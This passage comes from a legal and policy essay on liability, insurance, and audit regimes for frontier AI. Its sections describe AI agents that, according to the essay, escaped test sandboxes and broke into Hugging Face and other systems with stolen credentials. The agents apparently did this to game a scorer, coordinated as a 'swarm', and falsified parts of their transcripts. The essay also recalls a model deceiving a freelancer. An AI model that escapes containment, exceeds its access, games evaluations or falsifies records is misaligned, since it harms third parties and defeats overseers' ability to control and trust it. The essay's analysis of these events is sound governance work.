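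But the developer will not always be the one who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Only the heating company knows which homes are occupied. If the developer always pays the customer and has trouble recovering anything from the heating company, the heating company has less reason to keep that information up to date. Negligence claims against deployers are therefore still useful, even where developers are strictly liable.

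Leicht's other complaint, that liability gives developers no credit for benefits, is weak here. If the software saves each household 100 euros a year, most will accept a bill that is 10 euros higher. For models that developers give away, the EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software solves part of the problem, but anyone injured by such a model then has no claim against its developer under the directive.

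In 2025 Dean Ball proposed limiting developers' liability more directly. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. This would give careful developers more certainty, but victims would depend on the certifier having checked the right things.

Strict liability also eases Ramakrishnan's worry that a developer might avoid investigating a danger for fear of creating evidence against itself. Because the developer has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, it gains less by not investigating. The EU defence for undiscoverable defects has much the same effect, because it depends on the best knowledge available to anyone. A developer could still benefit from keeping an alarming discovery secret, since that might delay when others could discover the defect.

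### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

All these arguments depend on the developer being able to pay damages. A developer can pay for a frozen house, but the harms that worry Cohen and Bengio might amount to thousands of times what any company is worth.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the firm cannot lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $100 million a year, which is one-fiftieth of the expected harm.

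Suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending $0.2 billion a year on safety. This would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm to society but save the firm only $0.05 billion in expected liability, so the firm has no financial reason to do it. Stricter liability wouldn't help, because the firm would go bankrupt either way. The problem is smaller for the leading developers, which are worth far more than $10 billion. The same safety spending would make financial sense for a firm worth more than $40 billion. But a smaller company might cause just as much damage with a copied or downloaded model, and a catastrophe could leave no courts able to hear the claims.

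In 2024 Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, proposed making developers strictly liable for harms from the particular dangers of advanced AI, even without a defect, as the law already does for people who use explosives. Because some disasters would cause more damage than any company could pay for, courts would also award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

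In the example, the firm could not pay for about $4.9 billion of the expected annual harm. If its systems caused 20 warning incidents a year, courts would need to add $245 million to each award to cover this. With only one incident every 20 years, they would need to add $98 billion, which the firm could not pay either. Weil's method therefore works best when disasters have frequent, recognisable precursors. A system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to escape, as in Cohen's argument, might not provide any. The US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so judges would probably need a statute before they could award such sums.

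Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Any such framework would face the same limit whenever an attack did more damage than the company was worth.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017, would reduce this problem. If the firm in the example had to carry $50 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out 1% of that, or $0.5 billion, a year and would charge at least as much. Halving the risk would cut the premium by about $0.25 billion, so the firm would now buy the safety measure, which costs $0.2 billion. Victims would also have five times as much money available as the firm itself could pay.

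This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, insurance can weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, because somebody else will pay. Thousands of businesses may also be using one faulty model, so an insurer could face all its claims on the same day. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some ordinary business policies, which suggests that they did not yet trust their own estimates of the risk.

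American nuclear law shows what a government can do when private insurers will cover only part of a risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its large reactors. With about 95 such reactors, the two layers together provide about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims if damages exceed it.

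Two features of nuclear insurance would suit AI. The insurance covers anyone who might be liable for an accident, including suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company was to blame. Because every operator pays for the others' accidents, each also has a reason to care how the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

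With only eight frontier developers in the pool, each would have to promise about $1.9 billion to reach the same total, and $16 billion would cover about 3% of the $500 billion disaster. Developers could promise more, but the public would still bear any losses above the cap. Critics of Price-Anderson have long called this a subsidy for nuclear power. In the EU, a cap would also conflict with the new directive, which forbids member states to limit a manufacturer's liability to injured people. Article 8 allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot get compensation from anyone else, but does not require them to.

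Nuclear insurers have also been able to rely on the government to help judge a reactor's safety, since it licenses every plant and keeps inspectors on site. An insurer of frontier AI would have to rely on the developer's own account, or on an outside auditor with enough access to check it.

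## AI agents break into outside systems in 2026, and legislators respond

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The best-documented break-ins happened while the developer was testing a model, so nobody had bought the system and no customer was giving it instructions. These cases therefore fit awkwardly under both product law, which usually starts from a sale, and agency law, which usually starts from a principal.

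### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

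OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

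The problems had started in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from a test environment that should have prevented it | An internal OpenAI team saw this, and saw an agent using an improvised message board |
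| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the public |

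OpenAI also let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on tasks like these looked for a way to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

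METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not examine the earlier warnings or the company's response, and relied heavily on AI agents to review transcripts too long for people to read. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed every removal that was important to the conclusions.

### Other incidents

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and they reportedly made attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties". Independent researchers also blame OpenAI agents for a May attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which had to temporarily stop accepting new accounts. OpenAI said it was investigating that attack.

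Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. So the problem affected more than one company's test environment.

### Before there is a product

Hugging Face is in much the same position as the neighbour of a test track when a carmaker's prototype crashes through the fence. The neighbour can sue the carmaker for testing carelessly, but a product liability claim would be difficult because the carmaker has not sold the car. The Restatement's definition of a product requires commercial distribution, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, but OpenAI was running it without safeguards that the customer version has.

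Weil modelled his proposal on strict liability for dangerous activities such as blasting. That liability applies even when nothing has been sold, so it suits an escaped AI agent better than product law does. But courts rarely extend it to new activities, so a legislature would probably have to.

The EU's rules have the same gap. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It does apply to tests in real-world conditions, but that term means planned trials, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before marketing them. The Code of Practice requires a provider to assess risks during development, but it may not cover a prototype that the provider never means to sell. The new product liability directive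 would not help Hugging Face either, because companies cannot claim compensation under it.

In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, secureainow complains that US legislators focus on testing public-facing products before release, while no federal framework covers what AI agents do inside the companies that develop them.

### Whether the agents were on a frolic

Agency law doesn't require a sale. OpenAI set the task, controlled the computers and could stop the test, so it is the only plausible principal.

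If the law treated the agents as employees, OpenAI could still argue that they were on a frolic that served none of its purposes. An employee who burgles another firm to steal the marking scheme for a staff exam is arguably acting for himself, and OpenAI could say the same of its agents. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for what they called the "swarm".

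DeMott's rule that software is a tool defeats this argument, because a tool cannot go on a frolic. METR found that one agent gave work to hundreds of others, some of which passed it on, but all of them were running in OpenAI's tests, so a court also wouldn't have to work out which agent was in charge. If two companies' agents had worked together, someone would have to divide the responsibility between the companies, and the tool rule provides no method for doing that.

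### Whether OpenAI was careless

Negligence fits the facts better. The obvious precaution was to keep the hacking tests suspended in early July until the company understood what had gone wrong.

A court could weigh the cost of that precaution against the expected damage, as it could with a product's design. Suppose a longer suspension would have cost $2 million, and a well-informed engineer would have seen a 20% chance of another escape causing $15 million in damage to outsiders. The expected damage would have been $3 million, so a careful company would have waited. If the chance was 10%, the expected damage would have been $1.5 million, and restarting the tests would have been defensible.

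OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance. This may be a weak defence, because agency law generally attributes to a company what its human employees learn about matters within their jobs. OpenAI may therefore be treated as knowing what its internal team saw in May. Its better argument is that the agents exploited flaws nobody had known about, but the type of harm was foreseeable by then. OpenAI itself says that the guardrails on its commercial systems would have recognised the attack as unsafe, and it had not applied them to these tests.

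Hugging Face could still find it hard to recover its costs. Many US courts refuse to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent investigating and repairing systems. The evidence may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so even a developer's complete logs may be partly wrong.

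### Hacking laws and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a private claimant relying on the Act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it, causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

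Most of this looks straightforward to apply to the Hugging Face case, except the word "intentionally". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others carried on after similar reasoning. If a human suspect had written such a note, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of intent. But the statute punishes persons, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, since the company wanted them to hack a different target inside the test.

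Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. One of his engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither remark quite settles the legal question, because a person can intentionally access a computer without meaning harm.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intention would change little. A company's liability for hacking would still depend on whether its people had taken reasonable care, so the claim would resemble one for negligence.

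The leading ruling on AI agents and this statute came in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can find and buy products for the user. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026.

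According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges reasoned that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool "however advanced" it may be. Perplexity's servers processed screenshots and sent back instructions, while the user's browser communicated with Amazon. So the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably had not. The judges also worried about making criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser.

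At Hugging Face, by contrast, no user had asked for anything, the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and they got in with other people's login details. If the agents were tools here too, only OpenAI could have been using them. The reasoning that protected Perplexity would therefore help a claimant show that OpenAI accessed the servers, but not that it did so intentionally.

The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, and that Amazon can still bring contract or tort claims. The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, so the case continues.

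### Lawsuits and inquiries

In November, Dickinson Wright listed two lawsuits against OpenAI, neither filed by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed one in a California court on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group may struggle to show that it can sue, since the California statute gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data.

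Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law. He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. Such an order would be close to a development licence and, unlike most product rules, would apply to models before release. It would also be unusually broad for a state court order about a company's research.

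On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without deciding what an AI agent is. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the agency, told a Washington panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). But an unfairness claim would require substantial injury to consumers, which may be hard to find in a break-in at a technology company.

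Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation in September. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he told Altman that letting the agents continue for weeks was "reckless" and demanded information by 1 October.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley also chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI", at which Altman declined to testify. The most useful witness on control was METR's president, Chris Painter, whose written evidence was published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports his warning that agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to monitor them. He asked developers and the government to publish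 more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

If Painter is right, courts cannot expect a person to approve every step, because no company could arrange that. They would have to judge whether the monitoring software was good enough and whether the company had isolated the test properly.

"At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said, as quoted by MeriTalk, and he argued that whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the harm. His fellow Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott were more concerned about competition. Ernst acknowledged the risks but said the United States had to keep innovating and not fall behind China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Democrats on the panel wanted binding rules, and Richard Blumenthal dismissed the voluntary accord that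 AI companies had signed at the White House the day before.

The argument about China has some force, because an American court can make an American developer pay far more easily than it can a Chinese developer. But weak containment also causes delays. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the break-in, and a rule that had made it investigate properly in June might have delayed it less. The senators' argument is stronger against liability for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, but Hawley's bill does not appear to impose that kind of liability.

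### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on 1 October. Hawley's slogan for it is "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. The bill that MeriTalk describes is narrower. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups:

- operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss;
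- developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. The US and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either group.

Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. It requires more than carelessness but less than intention, so prosecutors would not have to show that anybody intended the break-in. It is odd to say that an *agent* recklessly causes damage, since software has no legal state of mind. Hawley's description in the *Washington Post* makes more sense, because he wrote about users who deploy agents "in a reckless way".

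OpenAI would have trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring that ability. A case like Hugging Face's would probably depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the evidence would be much the same as in a negligence claim. As reported, the bill doesn't require a sale, so it would cover the period before a product reaches the market. But if OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable and the agents got out anyway, Hugging Face would bear the loss.

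The new bill differs sharply from Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products outright. The new bill's standard for developers is also harsh in one respect, because "had reason to know" is a negligence standard, and people do not usually go to prison for negligence. Participants in the panel Keith describes warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind just because its agent did something unlawful.

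Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act is less relevant to these cases because it would protect the users of AI agents, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had no users. Warner formally introduced the bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), cited the incident.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, deals with stopping an AI system rather than paying for the damage it causes. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers companies that sell access to AI systems, earn at least $500 million a year from them, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a serious incident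 within 15 days of learning about it.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that an emergency stop needs a trigger specified in advance. This applies only partly to the bill, which leaves the decision to an official who can respond to something no programmer anticipated. But the bill still has to define when the official may act, and its triggers differ widely in how much they cover. One is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. At 25,000 euros of damage per house, the thermostat software would have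 to freeze thousands of homes to reach that amount. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition includes a model that cheats at its work in some trivial way.

Lieu thinks it is better to write imperfect triggers now than to improvise later. He points to the export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June. He says the government had "no graduated options" then between inaction and a shutdown. That is a good argument for the bill's smaller steps, such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version. Switching versions would also help with systems that are unsafe to stop abruptly, such as one heating houses in a frost.

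The bill might not have applied in July, however. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack grew out of a structured test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. But the bill also seems to require that the technology has been offered to someone, and OpenAI would answer that it had never offered the prototype. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew where the attack had come from, which may explain the testing exclusion. The Secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but only Congress could change the definition of an incident.

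An order would also have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July. With 15 days to report, the company could have waited until 4 August to tell the government.

On 6 August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November, Dickinson Wright still described the AI Agent Accountability Act as a proposal and found no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

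## Outside audits move from voluntary practice into law, 2023 to 2026

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring the largest frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their safety work. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring such an audit.

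Until then, developers had decided which outsiders could test their models. In early 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the team that later became METR, which tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. With some assistance, the model persuaded a freelancer to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers judged that it could not yet keep itself running on its own, but they never had the final version and could not retrain the ones they had. That July, seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release, but the companies still chose the testers and decided how much access to give them.

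### What an auditor can check

Auditors of AI companies can do at least four jobs. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor of capabilities would have asked whether OpenAI's models could break into another company's servers. An auditor of safeguards would have tried to get out of the test environment. An auditor of procedures would have checked whether staff who saw an agent reach the internet in May had to tell the people running the tests. An auditor of public claims would have compared OpenAI's statements about its testing with its internal records.

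OpenAI hardly needed the first of these, because it was already measuring hacking ability. The check on procedures might have helped most, since the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the agents' message board.

An auditor's findings also depend on the level of access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence about the system itself, not just its documentation. The same paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but that is too strong for a model that can recognise a test, since it may behave differently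 when tested.

Slightly more access can let an auditor find a fault in far fewer trials. Suppose an AI agent has a 3% chance of shutting off the heating in a frost. An auditor who runs 20 trials has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.97^20). If the decision comes down to a single word and the auditor can see the probability the model gives to each possible word, the auditor can read the 3% directly from one trial.

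White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the model's internal numerical values. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, for example, a white-box auditor can train the refusal away and test whether the model can explain it, while a black-box auditor learns only that it refuses. The test matters if thieves might steal the model, because they could train the refusal away too.

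The final type of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box," covers training methods, code, internal test results and other company records. An auditor would have needed this access to learn about the May escape, and questioning the model, however extensively, would not have been a good substitute.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises. This is a reasonable compromise, but it can slow auditors down a good deal, and they may have little time. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI.

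### Three state laws, one audit

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois followed the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act closely. The main differences concern verification and dates:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | The same |
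| What an outsider must examine | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance with the law's main safety section |
| Who appoints and pays the auditor | No auditor required | No auditor required | The developer |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that mentions any outside evaluators | Much the same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
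| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |

The annual audit is an old idea. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required one too.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mostly checks whether a developer has written a safety framework and followed it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no limit on how large the remaining risks can be. If a developer promises to test its models for hacking ability once a year and does so, it has kept its promise, even if it should test far more often.

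The audit also covers the truth of public claims, because the audited section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and receives "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself. A developer can restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises.

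The fines are small for companies of this size. If a thorough audit cost $4 million a year, a developer would save money by refusing the audit and paying the maximum fine every time. Most will probably comply anyway, since an open refusal would alarm their customers and make a harsher law more likely.

The law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in as a "critical safety incident". The agents didn't kill or injure anyone, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The separate duty to report on risks from internal use may be more useful. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, developers must send the state's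 emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use.

### California regulates the auditors

California has so far focused more on who conducts audits than on requiring them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, whose text and earlier drafts appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

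Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. Those that do can choose which one to hire and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, but SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the findings about a particular model. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its designation.

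A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more generally. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first join a state register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These are audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Frontier developers might commission few of them at first, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

Here too, the audited company can pay the auditor. The public can see the auditor's qualifications and a description of its methods, but the audit report goes to the company. The report must state what the auditor did not assess and what access it lacked, which should make it harder to present a few black-box tests as a full examination. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

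AB 1405 forbids auditors to check their own work or to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months before taking such a job. The enacted version lets an auditor who has given a company a favourable report start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it and it carries no fine.

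Illinois lets developers satisfy its law by following equivalent federal law or guidance, as long as it requires independent audits. The accord would probably not qualify, because companies sign it by choice.

Two developers had already promised to go further. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An annual auditor would read about training and internal tests months later, but an embedded evaluator could watch them as they happen, and might have asked in May why an agent was on the internet.

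The best-documented example of similar access is METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI, which came before these pledges. The visitors learned a lot that OpenAI's own report might have left out, but they arrived only after the attack. The usefulness of embedded evaluators will depend on whether they can see unannounced incidents and publish findings over the developer's objections. If the pledge is voluntary, the company can also ask the evaluators to leave.

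### Whether paid auditors tell the truth

In nearly all these arrangements, the company chooses who examines it. Economists have measured how this can affect audit results in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year and measure pollution in the plant's air and water. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

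Under the existing system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated the real cost at roughly 40,000 for the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that auditors had falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

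The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

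Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

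Gujarat's old audit system had reasonable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. California's register relies on similar protections. Illinois forbids a developer to tie an auditor's payment to that year's result or to have a financial interest in the auditor. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year, so auditors have much the same reason to be lenient as they did in Gujarat.

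The comparison has limits, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Engineers can also check a sulphur dioxide reading by measuring again, but no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate. A second auditor could still repeat a hacking test or check that a claimed incident log exists.

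Better information also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was prepared to use it. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants in the researchers' comparison had their electricity or water cut off at least once as a punishment. For a frontier developer in Illinois, the penalty is a $1 million fine. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while very few organisations can examine a frontier model. If there were only three qualified auditors, assigning them at random would be less of a safeguard, especially if one had recently worked for the developer.

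Even so, taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would not be difficult. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. Legislators could let the state agency appoint the auditors and add their fees to that charge. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident could also choose the auditor, since it would lose money by relying on a flattering report.

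### What an honest auditor still lacks

An auditor's independence does not help much without standards to audit against. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing, unlike accounting, largely lacks them. AB 1405 requires recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write both minimum and more demanding standards. The enacted version has the agency consider existing standards and lets would-be verification organisations propose their own methods.

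Supporters can reply that standards often develop through practice, and that auditors can meanwhile hold companies to their own promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Auditing a promise works when the promise is precise. An auditor can check whether a company ran every hacking test on computers with no route to the internet, but not whether it took "appropriate precautions".

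The shortage of auditors may ease, because a legal duty creates paying customers and developers have until 2028 to find an auditor. Illinois also lets an audit firm bring in outside experts on contract. California accepts licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules on independence. That enlarges the supply, but it also makes the outcome Leicht fears, a revolution supervised by Ernst & Young, slightly more likely. Accountants are good at checking whether a company followed a procedure, but they would need help to judge whether the procedure could contain an AI agent.

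An annual audit may also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. At OpenAI, about seven weeks passed between the first escape and the Hugging Face break-in. An audit in January would have missed all of these events, and the next one would have come too late. One reply is that procedures change more slowly than models, so an auditor who had found in January that warnings did not reach the right people might have prevented the later failure. Illinois also requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. Embedded evaluators address the problem more directly, if developers give them enough access.

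Tests that a model can recognise are a problem for private auditors and for public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. The deeper access that Casper and colleagues argue for would partly address this, because an auditor who can examine and retrain a model does not have to take its behaviour at face value. Checks on containment depend even less on the model's behaviour. For example, an auditor can establish that a test computer has an open route to the internet without knowing whether the model would use it.

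The last objection is that an audit could protect the developer better than it protects the public. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model, much as Dean Ball proposed. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption, which a claimant could try to rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Supporters argue that developers need some reward for submitting to a voluntary audit.

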